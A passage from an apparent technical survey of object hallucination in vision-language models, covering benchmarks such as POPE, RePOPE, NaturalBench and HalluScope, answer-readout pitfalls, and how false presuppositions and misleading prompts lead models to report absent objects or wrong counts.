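Li and colleagues suspected that the errors came from the data used to train these models to follow instructions, most of which was based on COCO images. If so, the models should hallucinate the objects that are most frequent in COCO. For each image, they calculated what share of a model's hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent kinds. Averaged over the images, this share was between 42% and 55% for the four models they analysed, although ten kinds are only an eighth of the 80. Common objects can also be hallucinated in fewer images, because fewer images lack them.

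The pattern was stronger for objects that appear together. In pictures with a dining table, 56–66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO.

This evidence is correlational and doesn't show where the models learned the pattern. Chairs and cups are common in photographs and texts, so the models could have learned to expect them at any stage of training. InstructBLIP, which hallucinated least, learned from a wide range of public datasets with short answers, while most of the others learned from instructions that a text-only model had written. Li and colleagues suggest that such instructions mention things the pictures don't show. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

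A "yes" might also be a habit of answering and reveal little about what the model detects in the picture. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the answers of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 with captions by the same models. InstructBLIP had answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 had answered "no" for 1,445, and 5 of them appeared in its captions. All 664 objects in InstructBLIP's captions had received a "yes", as had 961 of the 1,034 in MiniGPT-4's. The answers and captions are clearly consistent, but the "no" results are weaker evidence than they seem, since InstructBLIP's captions were only about eight words long and left out most objects anyway. Consistency also doesn't imply accuracy, because a model that associates kitchens with refrigerators can report one that isn't there in both its answer and its caption.

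### LLaVA-1.5 and the wrong tokens

LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, no longer answers "yes" to every question, but whether it appears to lean toward "yes" depends on the readout. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026, *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*) found this by accident while trying to reproduce a method for reducing hallucination. Their unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 in the adversarial setting (82.2%) than the papers they planned to compare it with reported for the same model (73.5–81.0%). In the evaluation code, they found a readout that could shift the score by itself.

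The language model's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes": with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space in front. "No" also has four. The readout in the code compared the model's raw scores, called logits, for only two of these eight tokens, the lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. Whichever had the higher logit counted as the answer. LLaVA-1.5 never generated either token in 9,000 questions. It always generated the capitalized forms with a space in front, which the readout ignored.

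Jayakumar and Thilak replaced this rule with one that compares the highest logit among the four forms of "yes" with the highest among the four forms of "no". The new rule's answer matches the generated word. The table compares the two readouts on the same run of the model.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tokens: yes-rate | 41.1% | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| Eight tokens: false acceptances | 43 (2.9%) | 112 (7.5%) | 182 (12.1%) |
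| Eight tokens: false rejections | 309 (20.6%) | 309 (20.6%) | 326 (21.7%) |
| Two tokens: yes-rate | 64.4% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Two tokens: false acceptances | 491 (32.7%) | 679 (45.3%) | 842 (56.1%) |

LLaVA-1.5 looks like another model that says "yes" too readily when the wrong tokens are used, but with the right ones it leans slightly towards "no", and most of its errors are false rejections. Plausibility still has a strong effect, as the model accepted about four times as many absent objects in the adversarial setting as in the random one. An interpreter like this would be fairly reliable on an object that is unlikely in the scene, such as "a giraffe", but would wrongly accept roughly one picture in eight when the absent object is one that usually belongs there.

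The plausibility of an absent object also affects the logits of the unused tokens, even though they play no part in the model's answer. When the model correctly answered "no" about an absent object, the two-token rule turned that answer into a "yes" in 31% of cases in the random setting, 41% in the popular one and 50% in the adversarial one.

LLaVA-1.5 does lean towards "yes" on some kinds of question. As the previous section described, it said "yes" to 80% of the questions derived from Winoground captions whose correct answer was "no". In those questions, the objects are usually present and the error is in how they relate to one another. The tendency to say "yes" evidently varies with what the question is about, so a cut-off that works for "a chair" may fail for "a chair on top of a table".

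The 2023 results for the original LLaVA probably don't stem from the same mistake, because Li and colleagues searched the generated text for "yes" and "no" instead of comparing logits. They warn that this can misclassify answers that contain neither word. When Jayakumar and Thilak tried searching the text on InstructBLIP, it didn't begin with the answer, and the search found a "yes" every time, which gave an F1 of exactly 66.7%. Reading the logits of the right tokens gave 81.8% in the adversarial setting. But in 2023, the text search used for LLaVA found fairly balanced answers from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, so LLaVA's yes-rate was most likely real.

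Token numbers don't carry over between models, either. Qwen2-VL, which has a different vocabulary from LLaVA-1.5, had an adversarial F1 of 84.6% with its own tokens. With the eight token numbers from LLaVA-1.5, its F1 was 0 because the rule never returned a "yes". With the two numbers, its F1 was 66.7%, the same as for a model that always answers "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak recommend deriving the tokens from each model's own vocabulary and recording the first token it generates for every question.

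How much the problem affects published results is unclear. In Jayakumar and Thilak's tests, switching readouts moved the adversarial F1 by 6.1 points, which is more than the improvement reported in five of the six papers they surveyed. None of the six specifies which readout it used, and their baselines for the same unmodified model range from 73.5% to 82.1%. *ESC* (2026), which isn't among the six, does specify that fixed rules determine the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak don't claim that any of the improvements is spurious. They also ran LLaVA-1.5 with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so their scores aren't directly comparable with published ones.

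### Attention to the image

A model may say that an absent refrigerator is present because it attends too little to the image and relies on what kitchens usually contain. Jayakumar and Thilak tested this explanation on the 3,000 adversarial questions. They measured how much attention the last text position, where the model produces its answer, gives to the 576 image positions, averaged over layers 14 to 20 of 32.

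The model's attention to the image was higher when its answer was wrong (0.0801) than when it was correct (0.0738), a difference of about half a standard deviation. It was higher for false acceptances than for correct acceptances (0.0833 and 0.0780), and higher for false rejections than for correct rejections (0.0783 and 0.0700). Jayakumar and Thilak suggest that the model searches the image harder when it is uncertain, though they didn't test that.

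The result counts against simple remedies that treat a "yes" as less reliable when attention to the image is low. It is weaker evidence about whether the image or the language prior determines the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that, in similar models, much of the information about relevant objects moves from the image to the question's words and only then to the last position. Measuring attention directly from the last position to the image misses this indirect route. A model can also attend to the right part of an image and misinterpret it.

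The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" was a better warning sign. It averaged 2.07 for correct acceptances and 1.48 for correct rejections, but only 0.70 for false acceptances and 0.96 for false rejections. A system could use the size of this gap to pass doubtful images to a person. CLIP's similarity between the object's name and the best-matching patch of the image was only slightly higher for correct acceptances (0.151) than for false ones (0.138).

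Jayakumar and Thilak then tried nine corrections, most of which lower the logit for "yes" when some signal suggests that the model is unsure. None raised the F1 score. The best, which used CLIP's similarity, raised precision from 86.6% to 90.7% but reduced recall from 78.3% to 74.3%, and F1 fell from 82.2% to 81.7%. Their conclusion that the corrections failed depends on using F1 as the measure, however. The same figures imply that false acceptances dropped from 182 to about 114 and that accuracy rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.4%. This might be a reasonable trade for someone who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances. But the correction mostly amounts to a stricter cut-off and doesn't make the model better at distinguishing objects that are present from those that are only plausible.

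### Errors in the labels

Some apparent false acceptances are correct, because COCO's annotators missed some objects. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label of yes, no or ambiguous for each question. They then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions.

Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Typical errors involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the questions with the answer "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Here the annotators had labelled objects absent after overlooking people in the background or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Because an object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed, these errors were rarer in the random setting (0.3%) than in the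 popular setting (2.6%) or the adversarial one (2.2%, with a further 7.3% ambiguous).

This could explain much of the effect of plausibility. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models on both sets of labels, so we can check this from their counts. The table shows the share of absent objects that each of four models accepted.

| Model | Random, old labels | Adversarial, old labels | Random, new labels | Adversarial, new labels |
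|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 4.0% | 16.9% | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 7.1% | 33.7% | 11.0% | 31.0% |

With the corrected labels, the gap between the two settings shrinks but remains large. For InternVL2.5-78B, the adversarial rate was nine times the random rate before the correction and about three times afterwards. The random rates rise because objects mislabelled as present now count as absent, and models often accept them. Accepting a scooter as a motorcycle is also a false acceptance, but it has more to do with how the objects look than with which objects usually appear together. LLaVA-1.5 wasn't among the 17 models, so its fourfold difference may also be somewhat too high, but it is unlikely to be an artefact because the rates for its close relative LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna still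 differ by a factor of two and a half.

Under the old labels, models also gained points for saying "yes" to objects that weren't there. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 on POPE but fell to tenth after the correction. InternVL2.5-78B, which says "yes" less often, moved from twelfth to second, and Ovis2-4B moved from third to first.

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, in the last row of the table, still leans towards "yes". It said "yes" to 61% of the adversarial questions with the new labels, although only 44% of the objects were present. It missed only 3 of the 1,187 objects that were present, but said "yes" to 464 of the 1,497 that were absent. Many models, however, now get more than 90% of the questions right both for present objects and for absent ones, and Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the field needs harder tests as well as better labels.

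### NaturalBench: two images for every question

A model that always gives the same answer can get a respectable score on POPE because the score combines results for separate images. *NaturalBench* (2024) avoids this by grouping the questions. Each group has two similar images and two questions. The answer to each question, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?", differs between the two images.

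The dataset began with pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and the captioning model BLIP-2 had confused. ChatGPT used the two captions in each pair to write questions that would tell the photographs apart, and two annotators had to agree on every answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question. About three quarters are yes-or-no questions, and the rest are multiple choice.

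Besides ordinary accuracy, there are three stricter scores like Winoground's. Question accuracy requires the right answer to a question for both images, image accuracy requires the right answers to both questions about an image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but scores zero on all three. Random guessing gives 25% for question accuracy, 25% for image accuracy and 6.3% for group accuracy.

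| Judge | Accuracy | Question | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

BLIP-2 does worse than chance on all the grouped scores, which happens when a model keeps giving the same answer. Question accuracy is lower than image accuracy for nearly every model, so models are more likely to repeat an answer when the image changes than when the question changes.

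The grouping also removes the advantage of knowing in advance which answers are likely. GPT-3.5, trained on the questions and answers of older benchmarks without the images, scored far above chance on them and sometimes matched a LLaVA-1.5 that had trained with the images. For example, anyone who knows giraffes can guess the answer to one older question, "Is there a black giraffe in the image?" On NaturalBench, the same training left GPT-3.5 at chance.

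How much of the models' failure comes from favouring one answer? *NaturalBench* estimates this by predicting answer a₀ whenever

P(a₀ | q, i) − P(a₁ | q, i) > τ

where q is the question, i the image, a₁ the other answer and τ a threshold that is normally zero. For each group, one then adjusts τ until the model gives each answer twice. Group accuracy rises from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o. Some of this gain is due to easier guessing, because there are only six ways to give each answer twice, and chance rises from 6.3% to 16.7%. The remainder is still considerable. As with VQAScore, the probabilities contain information that the generated answer loses.

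An interpreter can't use this adjustment on a single new image, because the adjustment relies on knowing that two of the four answers are "yes". The interpreter could instead use a fixed threshold chosen on labelled examples, but the improvement would probably be smaller. NaturalBench is broader than POPE, with questions about attributes, positions, comparisons and counts. It includes only pairs that two other models had confused. A low score on NaturalBench therefore doesn't imply that a model hallucinates objects.

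### Reading internal features instead of words

The generated word and its probability both come from the end of the network. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, read the verdict from inside it. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small units that gather information from other positions in the sequence and output a vector. Their method, Sparse Attention Vectors, works like this:

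1. Give the unchanged model about 20 labelled examples for each possible verdict, and record the vector from every head at the last position.
2. For every head, average the vectors of the examples with the same label. This gives one typical vector for "yes" and one for "no".
3. Classify the examples by which typical vector is closer in cosine similarity, and keep the 20 heads that get the most right.
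4. For a new image and text, let each of the 20 heads vote in the same way and take the majority.

The most relevant test for an interpreter is the matching version of NaturalBench, where the model must decide whether an image and a caption belong together. Using Sparse Attention Vectors instead of VQAScore raised the group score from 32.1% to 53.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 35.6% to 42.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Both models evidently contain information about the fit between image and text that their probabilities for "Yes" don't fully reflect. On the question-answering version, the gains over generated answers were smaller, from 27.0% to 35.1% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 28.5% to 32.3% for Qwen2-VL.

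The gains were much larger on MHaluBench, where the model has to classify a claim about an image as hallucinated or not. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 80.8% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 24.0% to 85.1% for Qwen2-VL. But Mitra and colleagues also used the same labelled examples for LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights, and reached 78.3% and 84.8% respectively. Most of the improvement on MHaluBench therefore seems to come from the labelled examples and not from reading the answer from the model's internal features. On the matching task, LoRA brought LLaVA-OneVision to only 35.4%, so there the internal features improved accuracy well beyond what LoRA achieved.

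With labelled examples, a language-bottleneck classifier's decision may no longer depend only on the description. If the examples show the concept itself, such as hooked and straight bills, the selected heads may learn to recognize the birds from them. Examples drawn from many other descriptions would avoid this, because the heads could learn from them only what a good fit looks like in general. Whether that works for very different descriptions is uncertain. Heads that Mitra and colleagues selected on a test of harmful content reached 55.3% on MHaluBench, well above the generated answer but far below the 80.8% reached by heads selected on MHaluBench itself. They did not test the method on POPE, and it cannot be used with closed models because it requires access to a model's internals.

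### Scores in 2026

Papers still report POPE results in 2026, but mostly for older models, and scores for models released this year are hard to find. *DEEPO* (2026) reports 86.9 for GPT-4o and 81.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and additional training raised the Qwen score to 85.8. Scores are difficult to compare across papers. For example, *DEEPO* lists LLaVA-OneVision-7B at 69.8, while Neuhaus and Hein measured an average F1 of 87.9% and an accuracy of 88.7% for a LLaVA-OneVision model with the original labels.

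*PatchGate* (2026) supports the finding that LLaVA-1.5 now errs mainly by rejecting objects that are present. Its method, which uses a model's own inventory of the objects in an image, improved recall by 19–22% across the three settings but precision by only 1–3%. Most of the room for improvement was in objects that the model had failed to acknowledge.

The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) is a harder test that gives models several images at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 64.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 63.1%, but the average across 29 models was 36.1%.

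The closest result for models from 2026 is in *CDH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models follow common sense over what an image shows. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% for what seem to be ordinary images and 63.7% for images that contradict common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop, scoring 87.7% and 90.3%. On multiple-choice questions, however, Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% on the ordinary images to 81.7% on the others.

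## HalluScope: separating poor vision, expectation and suggestion

POPE's adversarial setting shows that models often accept absent objects that would suit the scene, but it doesn't show why. A model may see the picture poorly, or it may expect the object because of what else is in the picture. A question such as "What colour is the chair?" can also suggest the object by presupposing that it is there.

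Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate these influences. It has four questions for every image. For a photograph of a baseball game, they are:

- a question about a present object: "Does the image contain a baseball bat?"
- a question about a random absent object: "Is a statue present in the image?"
- a question about a plausible absent object: "Does the image contain a baseball cap?"
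- a question about an attribute of the plausible absent object: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

The correct answers to the first three are "yes", "no" and "no". For the last one, the model must not treat the cap as real.

### How the benchmark arrives at a baseball cap

HalluScope has two subsets of 3,000 COCO images each. One subset takes its object names from COCO's annotations, and the other takes them from Florence-2, an object detector with a wider vocabulary that includes baseball caps.

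A second program, Grounding DINO, then searches the image for each named object. An object counts as absent if the program finds no matching region, and as present if it finds one with a confidence above 0.6. In unclear cases, the multimodal model Qwen2-VL-7B decides from the cropped region and a caption of the whole image. For the baseball photograph, this process confirmed a belt, sunglasses, a baseball bat, a person and a chair.

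To find an object that is missing but plausible, Khayatan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind the fully corrected VisualGPTScore. Here PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two objects share an image and how often they would by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 50 show a bat, 40 show a cap and 30 show both. If bats and caps were unrelated, about 2 images would show both, so the ratio is 15 and the PMI is 2.7. If 500 images show a person, including all 40 with a cap, the ratio for person and cap is 2 and the PMI is 0.7. If 200 show a chair and 8 of those also show a cap, as chance predicts, the PMI is 0.

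A candidate's score for an image is the sum of its positive PMI values with the objects present. With these invented numbers, the cap would score 3.4 for a picture of a person, a bat and a chair. POPE's adversarial setting relies on how often objects appear together, which favours objects that are common everywhere. PMI corrects for this but inflates the scores of rare objects, as it does for rare texts. That may be why the ten best candidates for the baseball photograph include a wristlet and a power outlet along with a baseball glove and a knee pad.

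The list begins with "baseball player", but the photograph shows one, so the plausible object is the baseball cap, the highest-scoring candidate that the check finds absent. The bat is the present object because it has the highest PMI with the cap. The statue is a random choice. The language model GPT-5 mini writes the question about the logo.

### What each drop in accuracy isolates

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the five models, on the subset that uses COCO's annotations.

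| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Attribute of plausible absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop from random to plausible objects to expectation, and the further drop on attribute questions to the presupposition. The first drop is 29.2 points for InternVL3.5, 15.7 for Qwen2.5-VL and 36.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The second is 23.3, 16.7 and 48.3 points, respectively.

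The evidence for suggestion is stronger, because the image and the object stay the same and only the question changes. When asked directly, LLaVA-1.5 denied that the plausible object was present in 54.6% of images, but when the question presupposed the object, it went along with the presupposition in all but 6.3%. It must therefore have gone along with the presupposition for at least 88% of the objects it had denied. The minimum is 36% for InternVL3.5 and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL.

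However, the questions differ in format as well as presupposition. The direct ones end with "Please just answer yes or no", while the attribute question is open and doesn't offer "no" as an answer. GPT-5 mini grades the open answers, with instructions to mark a reply correct if it is ambiguous or doesn't mention the object. A reply such as "a red letter B" might therefore pass, so the models may accept presuppositions even more often than the table shows.

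### Whether the models see well enough

Khayatan and colleagues infer from the high scores on present and random objects that the models' vision is generally adequate. But these questions are easy. A model that recognized only that the picture shows a baseball game could guess that there is a bat and no statue, but it would also guess that there is a cap. We would therefore expect a model with only a rough impression of the scene to score high on the easy questions and lower on plausible objects. A better test of vision would ask about present objects that are small or out of place.

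Some of the labels are also uncertain. Florence-2 reported a baseball cap in the photograph, but the later check overruled it. Batters usually wear helmets, which look much like caps, so a model could answer "yes" because it mistook a helmet for a cap, rather than because it expected one. Qwen2-VL-7B helps decide the labels and is also one of the models tested. It scores highest on plausible objects, above its successor Qwen2.5-VL, possibly because the labels share some of its errors. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes other benchmarks that delete an object from a picture while keeping its surroundings, which avoids much of this uncertainty.

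*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that poor vision isn't the whole explanation. Its idea comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who found in 1975 that people were more likely to report later that they had seen an object if a question had falsely presupposed it was there. The test uses 258 COCO images and asks about absent objects that resemble something in the picture, such as a magazine where there is a newspaper. It also has a control that HalluScope lacks, a false presupposition about an absent object that doesn't particularly resemble anything in the picture. The table shows average accuracy for ten models.

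| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is a present object in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is an absent lookalike in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is an ordinary absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is an absent lookalike? | 43.5% |

The presupposition caused errors even for ordinary objects, and many more when the picture contained something the model could mistake for the object. If resemblance and presupposition had acted independently, about 43% of the answers to the last question should have been wrong, but 56.5% were.

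Reasoning before answering made this worse. For the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways, accuracy on the last question fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. More than two thirds of the errors made with reasoning concerned objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus generated reasoning that there was no licence plate but that an answer was still required, then placed the plate to the right of a street sign. People who checked a sample of the labels confirmed that 113 of 114 objects labelled absent were absent, so wrong labels can't explain many of the errors.

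Presuppositions also affect language models when there is no image. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning fell from 59.5% to 44.9% as the questions presupposed a claim more strongly. The accuracy of Qwen 3 8B with reasoning barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.3%, so the effect varies a lot between models.

### Familiar things with an altered detail

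Expectation can mislead a model even when the question suggests nothing false. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were right every time about the original pictures, but their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered ones and 2.12% on the altered animals. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94% gave the usual number of legs, whereas random miscounts would be spread over several numbers.

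The models also failed at a task close to an interpreter's. Asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent for other subjects, they judged 25.11% of the altered pictures correctly and falsely accepted nearly all the rest. Telling them to rely only on what was visible raised counting accuracy by less than two points. Removing the background raised it to 38.14%, so some of the expectation seems to come from recognizing the subject. Printing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy to 12.56%, so naming a category in a description can itself strengthen the expectation.

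Vo and colleagues tested whether the image network in a small LLaVA-OneVision model had detected the extra leg by training a linear classifier on the network's output. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the language model overrides what the image network has detected.

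The experiment leaves room for other explanations. An image generator had added the fifth leg, and the classifier may have learned to recognize traces of the editing. The complete model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it is poor at this kind of task even when prior knowledge doesn't suggest a number. A linear classifier applied to the language model's last layer still reached 89.08%, so much of the information was evidently available just before the model answered, but the model failed to use it. Mitra and colleagues found much the same when they read verdicts from internal features.

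### Text that contradicts the picture

A prompt can also state something false outright. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an image, a question and a short text that supported a wrong answer, and warned them that the text might contain errors. On general questions about photographs, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 79.45% without the text to 28.69% with it. GPT-4o fell from 78.39% to 70.75%, while Claude Sonnet rose from 66.88% to 68.17%.

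Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model followed the text or just became confused, so Deng and colleagues looked at cases where a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. When a model given both repeated one of these answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the text's answer 85.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 9.6%.

When the text was misleading, telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy only to 34.27%. Training it on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, raised that accuracy to 71.25% but lowered accuracy on questions without added text by about two points. Another model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more often when the text came before the image.

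An interpreter normally receives the description as something to check, so these results don't give its error rate. But they are a good reason to avoid prompts that present the description as a fact, such as "This is a bird with a hooked bill. Does the image fit?"

### Training on grounded answers

Khayatan and colleagues also tried to train models to challenge false presuppositions. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same question about an image, one that better fits the image and one with a hallucination. To produce many of these pairs, they give the model a correct or a misleading hint about which objects are present. The loss for each pair is:

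L = −w · log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the better and worse answers, given the image and the question. π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the probability of the better answer increases more, relative to the original model, than the probability of the worse answer. The weight w is larger when the answers differ clearly, for instance when only one mentions an object that isn't in the image.

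The table shows the effect of training on 20,000 pairs. The HalluScope figures are averages over both subsets. CP-Bench is a separate test with 750 true and 750 false presuppositions.

| Correct answers (%) | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | Qwen2-VL before | Qwen2-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope, present | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| HalluScope, random absent | 89.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
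| HalluScope, plausible absent | 58.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| HalluScope, attribute | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| CP-Bench, false presupposition | 0.5 | 73.5 | 19.2 | 75.0 |
| CP-Bench, true presupposition | 100.0 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |

The models now challenge most false presuppositions, but they also reject many true ones. On HalluScope, LLaVA-1.5's rate of wrongly rejecting objects that are present rose from about 5% to 16%. The average of the two CP-Bench rows measures the gain more fairly, because a model can't raise it just by denying more. That average rose from 50.3% to 73.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53.6% to 72.3% for Qwen2-VL.

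Qwen2-VL's results also support treating suggestion as a separate problem. Its score on attribute questions rose by 25 points, while its object recognition hardly changed. It seems to have learned not to accept a prompt's assumptions automatically, without getting better at perceiving what is in the image.

Models may learn to accept presuppositions from their training. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues that this happens when every training question concerns an object that is in the image. Versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on such questions described a bicycle where the image showed a scooter, while a version trained on descriptions pointed out the mistake. The evidence is a handful of examples rather than a measured rate.

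### GPT-4V and the closed models of 2026

Khayatan and colleagues tested only open models, and neither Vo and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4V. The nearest result is from HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that includes edited images. Vo and colleagues list GPT-4V as the best model on it, with 31.4%. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.6% on HallusionBench for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two figures may not be comparable, because HallusionBench has several measures of accuracy.

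Models have also improved on the altered pictures of familiar things. The best of the original five models, o4-mini, scored 20.25% on the counting questions, and GPT-5 later scored 30.72%. Lan and colleagues report 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although their figure seems to include the yes-or-no questions. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models an original and an altered image together, with questions about which objects exist. GPT-5 was right in 65.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 54.2% and the open model InternVL3.5-8B in 1.2%.

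Suggestive wording remains a problem for several closed models. Lan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture can't confirm, such as what is inside a closed box. The correct choice was always "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 58% of cases, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 in 23%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11%. They deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong in an earlier run, so the comparison is unfair to Gemini and the figures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

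Models do better on less selective tests. On misleading questions about scientific figures, *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports resistance scores of 0.80–0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 0.91–0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best closed model that Wang and colleagues tested, correctly handled 74.8% of the presuppositions about lookalikes, but only 36.8% when it reasoned first. It may have had an advantage because it had chosen the lookalikes.

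### Removing the presupposition from a description

Descriptions can contain presuppositions too. "The cap has a red logo" takes a cap for granted. A language-bottleneck classifier could easily infer such a description if all its example images show caps, and then have to apply it to an image without one. The safer version is "There is a cap, and it has a red logo", which turns the presupposition into a claim that the interpreter has to check. The classifier can check the claims separately:

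1. "Is there a cap in the image?"
2. "Does the cap have a logo?"
3. "Is the logo on the cap red?"

It accepts the image only if all three answers are "yes" and, like Davidsonian, skips the remaining questions after a "no". If the batter is bare-headed and the model correctly answers "no" to the first question, it is not asked about a logo.

HalluScope's results give a rough estimate of how much it helps to ask first whether an object is in the image. Doing so would have stopped LLaVA-1.5 from describing at least 54.6% of the plausible absent objects, compared with the 6.3% it avoided when the question presupposed them. For InternVL3.5, the figure would have risen from 41.6% to at least 64.9%, and for Qwen2.5-VL from 64.8% to at least 81.5%. Asking first would also cause some false rejections, since the three models overlook between 1.4% and 6.0% of the objects that are present. An interpreter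 may gain less because it usually answers yes-or-no questions, and "no" is a correct answer to "Is the logo on the cap red?" whether the logo is blue or there is no cap. HalluScope doesn't test that kind of question.

Splitting the description into questions removes the suggestion but not the expectation. Even when asked directly, these models accepted between 18.5% and 45.4% of the plausible absent objects. Splitting doesn't help with a five-legged puma either, because "Is there an animal?" is easy and models still get "Does it have four legs?" wrong. Later questions must also keep referring to the cap. If the third were just "Is there a red logo?", a plain cap next to a shirt with a red logo would pass.

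## Prompts that state a wrong count or colour

A prompt can also be wrong about things that are in the picture, such as their number or colour. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* by asking models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. If a model describes four without correcting the number, they call the result a prompt-induced hallucination. (Khayatan and colleagues use the same term for errors that false presuppositions cause.) Counts suit this test because the right answer is clear and the experimenter can choose how far the prompt is from it.

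### From correcting the prompt to repeating it

Rudman and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) on images from CountBench, a collection of pictures that show a known number of similar objects. They first asked each model a plain question, such as "How many waterlilies are there in the image?", and kept only the images it counted correctly. They then told the model to "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image", using a number one to five higher than the true count. A program took the first number in the response, ignoring negated ones such as "there are not eight", and compared it with the prompted count and the true count.

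When an image showed two to four objects, the models mostly gave the true count, but they repeated the prompt's wrong number in about 20–40% of cases, mainly when it was one too high. Above four objects, they rarely gave the true count. The rate at which they repeated the wrong number approached 80–90%, and how far off the number was no longer made much difference. LLaVA-OneVision must have repeated it less often than this for many of the larger counts, because its rate averaged only 42.6% over all the images.

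The models often accepted even absurd numbers. In one case, a model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. In another, Qwen2-VL described two wine glasses as 52, arranged in a grid of 13 rows and 4 columns. The response repeated the user's number and added visual details to match it.

### How much the model's confidence matters

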